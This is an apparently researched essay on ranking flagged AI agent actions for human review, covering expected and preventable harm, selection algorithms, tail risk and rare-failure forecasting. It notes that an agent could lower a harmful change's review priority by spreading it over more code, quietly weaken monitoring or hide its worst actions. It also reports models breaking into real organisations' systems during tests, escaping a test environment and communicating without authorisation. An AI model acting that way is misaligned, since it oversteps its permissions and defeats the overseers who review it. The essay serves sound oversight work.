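| Edit to a settings file | 30% | 1 | 0.3 | 100% | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
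| Customer records sent to an outside address | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 10% | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| New payment rule that starts tomorrow | 2% | 200 | 4 | 100% | 4 | 40 | 0.1 |
| Refund that the company can still reverse | 10% | 20 | 2 | 100% | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |

Each criterion puts a different action first:

| Ranked by | Order of review |
|---|---|
| Probability | file edit, refund, payment rule, customer records |
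| Expected harm | customer records, payment rule, refund, file edit |
| Preventable harm | payment rule, refund, customer records, file edit |
| Preventable harm per minute | refund, file edit, customer records, payment rule |

The data transfer is one-thirtieth as likely to be harmful as the file edit, but the harm would be 1,000 times as large, so its expected harm is 33 times as high. It drops to third when the actions are ranked by preventable harm, because most of the damage was done when the records left the company. The payment rule drops from first to last when the ranking accounts for review time, because it takes 40 minutes to check.

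Social media companies have faced this choice for years. Meta, which owns Facebook, orders posts for human review by severity, by how quickly they are spreading and by how likely they are to break its rules. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a measure used at Meta called "integrity value", which is (predicted future views + a constant) × severity. It is a measure of preventable harm, since it leaves out past views, which reviewers cannot undo. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), an account of Facebook's review queues, describes a measure that also includes reviewers' effort. This "review value" is the rate of bad experiences that a review prevents, relative to the effort it takes.

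How much harm a review would prevent can also become clearer with time. In an example from *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025), a team can review one post per period, and standard rules always send it new videos, which might go viral. If the team waits one period to see whether a video spreads, it doesn't have to review a video that doesn't. Waiting works for a post that does its harm gradually, but a payment may do all of its harm at once.

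### Filling a fixed number of minutes

Choosing what to review within a fixed time is a *knapsack problem*, named after the task of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. If action i has preventable harm vᵢ and takes mᵢ minutes, and reviewers have M minutes, the company has to choose a set of actions S that will

maximise Σ vᵢ over S, subject to Σ mᵢ ≤ M

If every review takes the same time, reviewers avert the most harm by checking the actions with the most preventable harm. If review times differ, ranking by preventable harm per minute of review is optimal when reviewers can stop partway through an action and still avert a proportional share of its harm, because any minute spent on a lower-ranked action would avert more harm if spent on a higher-ranked one.

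However, a partial review is usually of no use, so ranking by value per minute can go wrong. Suppose a reviewer has 40 minutes for the four actions above. The reviewer works down the list and checks the refund, the file edit and the data transfer in 8 minutes, which averts 3.3 units of harm. The remaining 32 minutes are not enough to check the payment rule, although checking it alone would have averted 4 units. To guard against this, the reviewer can compare the list with the single most valuable action and choose whichever averts more harm. If the actions' values are independent, this always averts at least half of the harm that could be averted in the time available.

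The problem is small when each review is short compared with the whole budget. If the company's 500 weekly reviews average 20 minutes, its budget is 10,000 minutes. If no review takes more than 40 minutes, reviewers will fill at least 9,960 minutes before they reach an action that doesn't fit. No other use of those minutes could avert more harm, so they achieve at least 99.6% of the maximum that any selection of reviews could. The ranking can fall much further short of the maximum for a small team with one investigation that would take most of its week.

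Dividing by review time also moves actions down the list because they are hard to understand, a problem that more reviewer time would not fix. An agent could make a harmful change take ten times as long to check by spreading it over ten times as much code, which would cut the change's priority by a factor of ten.

### Near-duplicates and diminishing returns

Adding up the values of separate reviews assumes that the value of each doesn't depend on what else reviewers have read, which is false for near-duplicates. Suppose one of the company's agents runs the same harmless backup command 200 times a week, and all 200 runs score high enough to be among the 500 actions that reviewers read. One review would be enough for all of them. If the company grouped them, reviewers could use the other 199 reviews to read down to rank 699. With the normal scores used earlier, they would find 64 or 65 harmful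 actions instead of 58.

Makhijani and colleagues note that when two Facebook users report the same post at different times, they create two review jobs. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) explains that automation handles identical reports so that staff do not review the same thing repeatedly, and *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) lists grouping near-duplicate content among the key techniques for making human review more efficient. But grouping also spreads a reviewer's mistakes. If 199 deletions clear temporary folders and one with almost identical text clears a production database, a reviewer who gives the whole group a single verdict will miss the database deletion. A company should therefore group actions by what determines their harm, such as the system they affect and the permissions they use, as well as by wording.

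The general property is diminishing returns, which mathematicians call *submodularity*. Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, define it through the gain from adding an item x to a set. If f is the total value of a set, and S is contained in a larger set T that does not include x, then

f(S ∪ {x}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {x}) − f(T)

They illustrate it with sensors that each cover a disc of ground. A new sensor adds less coverage when many are already in place, because its disc overlaps more of the others.

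*Greedy selection* accounts for the overlap by recalculating every remaining action's gain after each choice. Suppose two flagged actions belong to the same incident, and reviewing either one would avert the same 4 units of harm. Reviewing a third action, from another incident, would avert 3 units. If reviewers have time for two actions and follow the original scores, they will review both actions from the first incident and avert 4 units. Under greedy selection, once they have reviewed one of those actions, the other's gain drops to zero, so they review the third action instead and avert 7 units.

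When all reviews take equally long, greedy selection always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* (2021) notes that no method that runs in a reasonable time can guarantee more in general. When review times differ, greedy selection by gain per minute does not have this guarantee. Trying every possible starting set of up to two actions restores it, but the number of calculations grows with the fourth power of the number of flags. For the company's 10,094 flags, that is on the order of 10¹⁶ calculations.

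A faster method takes the better of the greedy set and the best single item. Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026), in *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization*, proved, partly by computer, that it can fall to about 42.9% of the optimum but no lower. If the method stops at the first item that doesn't fit, instead of skipping it and continuing, the guarantee drops to 35.8%. In their worst case, many small items each duplicate a small part of two large, valuable ones, and once greedy selection has taken the small items, neither large one fits. This worst case requires a missed item that would use at least about 44% of the budget. With reviews as short as the company's, plain greedy selection again guarantees about 63% of the optimum.

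A company can approximate greedy selection with a diversity rule, such as a limit of 20 of the 500 reviews for any one agent or type of action. This is easier to run and explain, but it wastes reviews when one agent is responsible for most of the harm.

Neither method helps when reviewing flags together is worth more than the sum of reviewing each alone. An agent might copy a password in one step and use it in another, and a reviewer might recognise the theft only after seeing both. If each step is worth 1 on its own and the two together are worth 10, greedy selection counts each step as worth only 1 and may choose neither. Dutta and colleagues measure departures from diminishing returns with the *submodularity ratio*, which is the lowest value, across all sets of items, of the sum of the separate gains divided by the joint gain. It is 1 when returns diminish and at most 0.2 in this example.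 Grouping helps here too, if the company groups the steps of a task as well as the copies of an action.

### The argument for ranking by expected harm

The case for expected harm rests on five premises:

1. The purpose of review is to make total harm as small as possible.
2. All harms fit on one scale and add up, so one harm of size 1,000 is as bad as 1,000 harms of size 1.
3. An uncertain harm counts in proportion to its probability.
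4. The company's estimates of probability and severity are accurate enough to rank by.
5. Every review takes the same time and averts the same share of the harm, whatever else reviewers have read.

The conclusion follows from a swapping argument. If reviewers read one action and leave another with higher expected harm unread, swapping the two reduces the total expected harm. The company can repeat this until its reviewers are reading the k actions with the highest expected harm. The gain can be large. Reviewing 500 flags like the file edit would find 150 harmful actions and avert 150 units of harm. Reviewing 500 like the transfer of customer records would find only 5 harmful actions but avert 5,000 units, provided reviewers could still stop the transfers.

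Premise 5 is usually false, but the company can do without it by ranking on preventable harm per minute and recalculating for overlap. The first premise is also open to dispute, because review produces evidence as well as preventing damage. An agent's failed attempt to switch off a log might do no harm, but the company would learn a great deal about the agent from it. A company that wants to learn how often its agents misbehave, or to collect examples for training its check, has reason to rank partly by likelihood.

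Facebook rejected premise 2. Schultz (2018), in *Hard Questions*, defined the total impact of bad content as its views multiplied by the impact per view. But he wrote of terrorist propaganda and images of child abuse that "we can't numerically compare their impact". Facebook could only sort harms into categories and prioritize some over others, which he acknowledged was partly subjective.

Categories avoid false precision, but if reviewers work through them in strict order, every action in the top category comes before every action in the next, however improbable its harm, and lower categories may get no review at all. Makhijani and colleagues compared strict order with fixed shares in a simulation of one market with three segments of jobs, A, B and C, where A and C held most of the valuable ones. The fixed shares gave A and C together 60% of reviews and B 40%. Strict order achieved more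 review value when capacity was low, and fixed shares did better when it was higher. This was partly because the strict order ranked B above the more valuable C, so the result is weak evidence for fixed shares in general. The published plots also use simulated data with disguised scales.

### When the estimates are unreliable

To rank by expected harm, the company multiplies each score by severity, so the scores must be calibrated as well as correctly ordered. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as content moderators, shows that calibration and order are separate properties. A standard correction, temperature scaling, made every model's probabilities more accurate without changing any of its verdicts.

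Small probabilities are the hardest to calibrate, and when severity is high they matter the most. If the true chance of harm from the transfer of customer records were one in 10,000 instead of 1%, the transfer's expected harm would be 0.1 instead of 10, and it would drop from first place to last. Reviewers who read 300 similar transfers and find nothing wrong can be 95% confident that the chance is below 1%. To show that it is below one in 10,000, they would have to read about 30,000, which would take the company's entire review capacity for 60 weeks.

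Severity estimates can be even further off. Suppose 1,000 actions would all do the same harm, and the company's estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction (a standard deviation of 1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). The action with the highest estimate will then usually be overrated by a factor of more than 1,000. This is a severe form of the optimizer's curse, because multiplying by severity turns modest errors on a logarithmic scale into heavy-tailed errors in the score. Using a few broad severity bands reduces the effect, as does pulling extreme estimates towards the average for that type of action.

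### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

Suppose 600 of the company's flags in one week involve a system whose failure would do a billion units of harm, and the check never gives a probability below one in a million. Each of these flags has an expected harm of at least 1,000 units, 100 times that of the customer records, so they take up all 500 reviews. If one in a million is the true probability, reviewers will find a harmful action about once every 2,000 weeks, or 38 years, and in the meantime they will read none of the company's other flags. Philosophers call a similar problem "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny chance of a vast outcome determines every decision.

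This alone does not refute premise 3. If the estimates are right, the 500 reviews avert 500,000 units of harm a week on average and should not be used on anything else. But if the true probability is one in a trillion, each flag has an expected harm of 0.001 and belongs below all four actions in the first table. Reviewers cannot tell which is true, because ruling out even one in a million would take about 3 million reads. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on the lowest number that the check happens to produce.

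Ignoring probabilities below some minimum can leave out many negligible risks that add up to a serious one. If 100,000 actions a week each have a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, the company should expect one catastrophe a week, and a minimum of one in 10,000 would exclude all of those actions from review. A cap on severity avoids this, but it treats a catastrophe as no worse than the cap.

Reserving some of the reviews for severe risks seems more robust. The company could set aside 100 reviews for actions that could do extreme harm and use the other 400 on the rest, ranked by likelihood. With the normal scores used earlier, those 400 reviews find about 54 harmful actions, compared with 58 if all 500 are ranked by likelihood. The loss is small because the reserve replaces the reviews nearest the cut-off, which are the least likely to find harmful actions. The reserve also limits the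 damage if the estimates of extreme risk are meaningless, though 100 is an arbitrary number and the company still has to decide which actions qualify.

Ranking by severity can underrate harms that nobody has listed. A severity table that covers data loss, payments and leaks has no entry for an agent that quietly weakens the company's monitoring. If missing entries count as zero, that action goes to the bottom of the list even when the check scores it as almost certainly harmful. Giving unfamiliar actions a default severity would keep them in the ranking, and so would ordering a share of reviews by likelihood alone. A diversity rule across types of harm does not solve the problem, because it can only balance the types on its list.

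### A simulation of supervision policies

*Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates a supervisory body, such as a regulator or a company's ethics board, that receives more reports of AI risks than it can handle. The reports concern risks and incidents rather than single actions by an agent, but the body has the same kind of limited capacity for review.

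In the simulation, an average month brings 25 reports from the general community of users, 12 from crowdsourced exercises such as public testing events, and 5 from experts. Each report has a cost of supervision, a potential damage d, and an "accessibility" a between 0 and 1 for how easily someone could encounter or exploit the problem. Expert reports tend to have the highest supervision cost and potential damage but the lowest accessibility. Damage follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few reports are far worse than the rest. The researchers chose these settings to resemble earlier findings qualitatively. The damage scale for expert reports is 500 in the main text but 250 in a supplementary table, and the scale for crowdsourced reports is 200 in the text but 150 in the table.

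A report's priority is log(1 + a × d), so accessibility acts roughly like a probability. The researchers used the logarithm to stop extreme cases from dominating. It has this effect because the priority-based policy maximises the sum of priorities within a fixed total cost, and two reports with a × d = 100 add slightly more to that sum than one with a × d = 10,000. The logarithm wouldn't change a simple ranking, because a larger number always has a larger logarithm.

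The study compared four policies:

- non-prioritised: reports in order of arrival
- random: reports in random order
- priority-based: the set with the highest total priority that fits within the monthly capacity
- diversity-prioritised: the same, but with each priority multiplied by a score for how much the report adds to the variety of the set

The researchers ran each policy 100 times over 15 simulated months. They used the first three months to measure the workload and set capacity at half its average cost. Dividing mean damage by mean cost gives the damage addressed per unit of capacity.

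| Policy | Mean potential damage per processed report | Mean cost per report | Damage per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-prioritised | 181 | 8.6 | 21 |
| Random | 205 | 8.2 | 25 |
| Priority-based | 559 | 11.2 | 50 |
| Diversity-prioritised | 458 | 9.7 | 47 |

The priority-based policy addressed about three times as much potential damage per report as working in order of arrival. The reports it selected also took more effort, so it addressed about 2.4 times as much potential damage per unit of effort. The diversity rule reduced the potential damage addressed per unit of effort by only about 5%.

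The two policies that used priorities gave more of their capacity to expert and crowdsourced reports and less to community reports. They also gave more attention to security, ethics and long-term effects on society. Handling reports in order of arrival favoured community reports, and with them concerns about privacy and misinformation, but problems such as AI alignment got little attention and the backlog kept growing. Diversity-prioritised selection spread attention more widely than arrival order did, but Cebrian and colleagues warn that it too can overlook community reports about new behaviour and everyday use.

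A second model added feedback. Each source's incentive to report, I, changes every month according to

I(t + 1) = I(t) + γ × (π − β) × I(t)

where π is the share of the source's reports that the body processes, β is the share the source expects, and γ sets the speed of the change. The model keeps I between 0.5 and 1.5. Meanwhile, each type of risk becomes rarer when the body processes reports about it and recovers otherwise. Over time, experts' incentive to report rose while that of the community and crowdsourced groups fell. Security and alignment problems declined, but problems with user experience and content moderation returned. In the simulation only the community ever reports those two types, so the body would hear less about them just as they became more common.

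The researchers then applied the priority-based and non-prioritised policies to 152,296 toxic conversations from WildChat, a dataset of a million conversations with ChatGPT. They measured accessibility by the number of turns in a conversation, and both cost and damage by an automated toxicity score. The priority-based policy processed high-cost, high-damage cases first, as it had in the simulation. On ToxicChat, a dataset of 10,165 annotated exchanges with another chatbot, the mean priority of processed cases was 0.63 with prioritisation and 0.57 without.

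These tests confirm only that the policies select what their formulas specify. The simulated body has exact values for each report's damage and accessibility, so the study cannot show how priority-based selection performs when estimates are wrong. In the WildChat test, costly cases are also damaging ones largely because both numbers come from the same toxicity score. The feedback effect follows from the equations, and the study has no data on whether people stop sending reports when theirs go unanswered.

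The feedback is still plausible, and ranking flags could produce it without any change in how people report. Meta uses every decision by its reviewers to train its automated systems. An AI company that did the same while ranking by expected harm would collect training examples mainly of the harms it already considered severe. Its automated check would get better at detecting those harms but improve little on the others, which would then be even less likely to reach a reviewer.

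## The risk in the actions nobody examines

In the running example, 42 of the week's 100 harmful actions go unread even when reviewers start with the highest-scoring flags. The company can measure the risk in this unread remainder in three ways:

- the expected number of harmful actions, which is 42 a week
- their expected total harm, which is 42 times the harm that an average missed action does
- the chance of at least one catastrophe, meaning harm so large that the company could not absorb or repair it

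One of these figures can improve while another barely changes. If 20 of the 42 missed actions were careless file edits and the agents stopped making them, the expected number would fall by almost half, but the chance of a catastrophe would hardly change because those edits were unlikely to cause one.

### From 4% a week to 89% a year

Suppose each missed harmful action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The company gets through a week safely only if none of the 42 causes one. With n missed actions and a probability q for each,

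P(at least one catastrophe) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For one week this is 1 − 0.999⁴², or about 4%. In a year the reviewers miss 42 × 52 = 2,184 harmful actions, so it rises to 1 − 0.999²¹⁸⁴, or about 89%.

The expected number of catastrophes is n × q, which is 0.042 a week, or 2.2 a year. When n × q is small, it almost equals the chance of at least one catastrophe, so people easily confuse the two. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) confuses them in a footnote about a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one in a million chance of a harmful output. The expected number of harmful outputs is one a day, but the chance of at least one is about 63%, not 100%.

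More reviewing lowers the yearly figure slowly. The table assumes that reviewers who find a harmful action are in time to prevent the catastrophe.

| Reviews a week | Harmful actions missed a week | Chance of a catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99% |
| 500 | 42 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 29 | 78% |
| 3,610 | 10 | 41% |
| 10,094 (every flag) | 5 | 23% |

Doubling the review team from five people to ten lowers the chance from 89% to 78%. With a hundred people reading every flag, the chance would still be 23%, because the check fails to flag 260 harmful actions a year. To lower it to 1%, the company could miss only about ten harmful actions a year, a recall of 99.8%.

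### When misses share a cause

Misses are often not independent. The same agent may repeat the same mistake, or a flaw in the check may make it miss a whole class of actions. The table compares independent misses with two kinds of related misses. In every case, the average chance of catastrophe per missed action is 1 in 1,000.

| Missed actions | Chance in a week | Chance in a year | Expected catastrophes a year |
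|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.1% | 89% | 2.2 |
| Each week's 42 are copies of one action, so all cause a catastrophe or none does | 0.1% | 5% | 2.2 |
| There is a 10% chance that the rate is 1 in 100 all year, and otherwise it is zero | 3.4% | 10% | 2.2 |

The expected number of catastrophes is the same in every row, because expected values add whether or not the events are correlated. Correlation concentrates the catastrophes in fewer, much worse periods. In the second row, a bad week has 42 catastrophes. In the third, nine in ten companies would have no catastrophes and the tenth would have about 22 in a year.

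Correlation of this kind can therefore make a company look safer if it reports only the chance of at least one catastrophe. Reporting only that chance is reasonable if the company would not survive a first catastrophe. If it would survive, it also needs to know how many catastrophes could happen together.

### Heavy-tailed harm

The expected total harm depends on how unequal the harms are. A common model for very unequal harms is the Pareto distribution, in which the share of cases with harm above h is

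P(H > h) = h^(−α), for h ≥ 1

Harm is measured here in units of the smallest harm, the damage from a bad edit to a settings file. α is the *tail index*, and a lower α means a heavier tail. The average harm is α / (α − 1), which is 6 units when α is 1.2, so the 42 actions the company misses each week have an expected total harm of 252 units.

The share of that total that comes from the worst cases follows in three steps. The worst fraction p of cases are those with harm above p^(−1/α). Their average harm is α / (α − 1) times that threshold. Multiplying by p and dividing by the overall average leaves

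share of harm from the worst fraction p = p^(1 − 1/α)

With α = 1.2, the worst 1% of cases account for 0.01^(1/6), or about 46%, of the expected harm. The worst one in a million account for 10%. If harms instead followed an exponential distribution, which has a much lighter tail, the worst 1% would account for under 6%.

Recall by count can then say little about how much harm the reviewers prevent. The answer depends on which harmful actions they miss:

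| Recall by count | Harm prevented if they miss the worst | Harm prevented if they miss a typical mix | Harm prevented if they miss the mildest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 13% | 58% | 91% |
| 95% | 39% | 95% | 99% |
| 99% | 54% | 99% | 99.8% |

Almost half of the expected harm could remain even if a team finds 99% of harmful actions. The first column is an extreme case, but results would be closer to it if an agent hid its most damaging actions better than its others.

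Past losses are a poor guide to future losses when the distribution of harm has a tail this heavy. In half of all years, none of the company's 2,184 missed actions would do more than about 820 units of harm. A company that projected its losses from such a year would leave out the harms above that level, which make up 26% of the expected total.

The index of 1.2 is an assumption, and the results are sensitive to it. At an index of 2, the worst 1% of cases account for 10% of the harm. Real harms also have some upper limit. If no action could do more than 1,000 units of harm, the worst 1% would still account for 32% at an index of 1.2.

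### Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

Whether the company should worry more about the average or the worst case depends on how much harm a single mistake can do. In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". In such a situation, only the system's average behaviour matters, measured over a period much longer than its developers need to collect new data and retrain it. Christiano divided AI alignment into a low-stakes part and a part he called "handling catastrophes", and he thought only the first was clearly defined.

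His formal version uses three quantities. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can change the expected outcome, L the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on what happened, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with a fully aligned system, to be at most in proportion to

ρ × L × √T

When T grows a hundredfold, this limit grows only tenfold, so the average shortfall per decision shrinks. The guarantee is useful only if ρ × L, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

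Most of the company's file edits fit this description. Staff can restore a damaged file, and each week's discoveries can help improve the check. The company can measure, budget for and gradually reduce the cost of missing 42 such actions a week, and recall by count is a fair measure of progress. But if an agent deletes the only copy of the customer database, ρ alone is more than the company can bear, and later retraining does not restore the data. For actions like that, the company needs to know the chance of at least one catastrophe.

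Christiano's definition of low stakes also requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. An agent with permission to change its monitoring is therefore in a high-stakes setting, even if each change looks minor. Low-stakes settings can also be unsafe. Christiano describes a world in which every large change must be made in small pieces over thousands of days, and things still get worse because people do not understand any of the pieces. A larger review budget would not help there, because reviewers would read the harmful actions and approve them.

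### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

The 89% figure assumes an invented 1 in 1,000 chance that a miss causes a catastrophe, and a real company would struggle to measure its own chance. A year without a catastrophe would be weak evidence of a lower chance, because such a year has an 11% probability even at 1 in 1,000. After 2,184 harmless misses, the company could say with 95% confidence only that the chance is below about 1 in 730.

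Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to forecast failures that are too rare to show up in a test. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so every prompt has some probability p of producing a given harmful behaviour. Jones and colleagues call this its "elicitation probability". It can be informative even if every answer in the test was harmless. Their method has four steps:

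1. Measure p for each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n would exceed, ψ = −(log n + b) / a, and convert that score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one prompt in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. In base 10, −log p falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is two-thirds. Two more tenfold increases take it to about 2.7 and then 1.8, so the riskiest of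 100,000 prompts should produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested this with prompts meant to extract information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances from Claude models of 2024. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. They report that the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. This difference matters because a low forecast gives false reassurance.

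They also forecast the chance that at least one of n answers would be harmful. This is the company's third measure, but with a different probability for each prompt. Forecasts from 1,000 test prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20. If the company's weekly 4% were off by that much, the true figure would be 0.2% or 82%.

For most of these tests, the researchers used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence because calculating it takes little compute, though a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full answers repeatedly and checked them for a keyword, and the average error for the riskiest prompt was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also forecast misaligned choices, such as seeking power, on multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

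The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and that the ten highest scores already lie in the tail. Attackers who adapt to the model break the first assumption. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, although they expected the method to work beyond that. Even with a perfect forecast of how often its agents attempt something catastrophic, the company would still need to know how many of those attempts its reviewers miss.

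### What later work found

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all eleven models. The paper attributes such errors to the shape of the tail and to rare kinds of input. The forecast is too low if risk scores have a heavier tail than the straight line implies, and too high if the tail is lighter. If a kind of input appears in deployment but not in the test, the test scores may contain no information about it.

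The researchers built an example of the second problem, in which a model had to keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts were especially effective attacks. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. A company whose tests leave out a rare type of task would have the same problem, however carefully it fitted the line.

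Schwarzer and Niekum trained the model so that the forecast became accurate. In the password task, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks much less likely. They warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety, since a model might learn to leak the password later in its reply. They recommend checking trained models with measurements not used in training.

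Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to measure elicitation probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. They altered the model internally so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from the altered version, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. For example, if half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give those answers, the original's rate is about one in 10,000.

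Their results also show that checking one answer per prompt can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. When the researchers took one answer to each of 313 harmful requests from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 answers to each, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. Ordinary rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, and the researchers tested it only on single questions, not on agents that work in many steps.

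In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI replayed real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. Their forecasts of how often each kind would occur after release were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 instead of 35.2. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming its predecessor's rates would continue, but they were more accurate for most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

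Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000 and relied on deliberate stress tests for rarer dangers. At the invented company, one action in 10,000 is harmful, and one in 1,000 of those causes a catastrophe. That is one catastrophe per 10 million actions, a rate about 300 times below the threshold. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls simple sampling computationally infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

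One way to estimate the probability of a rare event is to break it into a chain of more common ones. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) first find a level of severity that only a small share of prompts exceed. They then search near those prompts for ones that produce more severe behaviour, and multiply the shares from each step. If the share is one in ten at each of three steps and one in five at the last, the probability is one in 5,000. With as few as 200 tests, they estimated how often models produce extremely long answers, and their method gives a probability for each level of severity. But they generate the prompts artificially, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

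### Anthropic's undetected incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The earliest incident dates from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began reviewing its past transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, and had found all three incidents by the next day. When Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

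In a letter to Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar puts the delay at "roughly three months" (Casar, 2026). That fits Anthropic's dates for the earliest incident, which imply a delay of between 12 and 16 weeks. The figure does not apply to all three incidents, because the letter dates one of the others to June.

Anthropic wanted to measure what the models could do, so it ran the tests without the classifiers and monitoring that it uses for released models. As a result, nothing flagged or scored the models' actions, and reviewers had no list to work through. Containment also failed, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environments, left machines that should have been isolated with internet access. Anthropic acknowledges that checking this access beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem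 sooner.

Six of the 141,006 test runs in the review, or about one in 23,500, were part of the incidents. A person who read 500 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have had to read about 15,400 for an even chance. Anthropic's staff found the six within a day because they knew from the OpenAI case what to look for.

The six runs are also a real example of related misses, since all six stemmed from the same misunderstanding and four affected the same organisation. In the most serious incident, the model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's live data. That is far from a catastrophe, but the three-month delay would have given a more damaging intrusion time to spread.

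Casar complained that Anthropic had not said who was responsible for reading the network logs, or whether these were the only incidents. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. Casar objected that outsiders cannot test this claim while the company withholds the logs. He also cited a different kind of failure at OpenAI, where an internal team noticed unauthorised communication between models in late May but did not escalate it.

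### Does catching most harmful actions make the remaining risk small?

Before a company can argue that its remaining risk is small because it catches most harmful actions, it has to know that it catches most of them. The invented company's reviewers find 58%, which is known only because the example fixes the number of harmful actions in advance. A real company might instead quote the 95% figure for its check, or a recall measured only where monitoring was running, which would have left out Anthropic's tests. Reviewing a random sample of the actions nobody read can give a better estimate.

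Another flaw in the argument is that a small share can still be a large number of actions. If the company's agents became ten times as active and the review team grew in proportion, recall would stay at 58%. But the reviewers would then miss 420 harmful actions a week, and the weekly chance of a catastrophe would rise from 4% to 34%.

The argument also assumes that the missed actions are no worse than the ones reviewers catch. When a small number of actions can cause most of the harm, missing a few of them is enough to make this assumption false. Finally, the argument assumes that the company can absorb or repair whatever damage a missed action does. This is true in low-stakes settings, but high-stakes settings are by definition those where the company can't.

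The best reply is that severe harm is easier to catch than ordinary harm. A command that deletes a database looks more alarming than a careless edit, so it should score higher. Suppose one in 1,000 of all the company's harmful actions is catastrophic, and the flagged catastrophic actions score 3.5 on average instead of 2. Reviewers would then catch 92% of the catastrophic actions, and the chance of missing at least one in a year would fall from 89% to 35%.

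Severe harm may also take several steps, each of which gives reviewers a chance to notice. If a catastrophe requires five harmful actions, and reviewers have an independent 42% chance of missing each one, they will miss all five 1.3% of the time. If catching any one action stops the attempt, the yearly chance of a catastrophe falls to about 7%.

Anthropic relies on a similar argument in its risk report of August 2026. In Zvi Mowshowitz's summary (*Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026), a model would have to think about a harmful plan so much to succeed even once that monitoring would catch it at least once. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic did not notice the break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. This is a strong objection to any claim that covers all of Anthropic's models at all times, but a weaker one to the monitoring itself, because the monitoring was switched off. He also doubts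 that dangerous misalignment would look different from the misbehaviour that developers already see and tolerate. If it looked the same, reviewers might read a warning sign and dismiss it.

The calculation for five steps also depends on misses being independent. Suppose reviewers always miss every step of one catastrophic attempt in ten, while the average miss rate per step stays at 42%. The yearly chance of a catastrophe then rises from 7% to 42%. Almost all of that risk comes from the attempts reviewers always miss, and adding more steps of the same kind would barely reduce it. The reply therefore works best for cases such as a long theft that leaves varied traces over several days, provided that someone reads them before the theft ends. It doesn't help when an agent deletes a database with a single mistaken command.

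## Random checks on what the ranking leaves out

To learn how many harmful actions it misses, a company has to read some actions that its ranking would have left out, or plant harmful ones and see whether its review process catches them.

### A ranking trained on its own results

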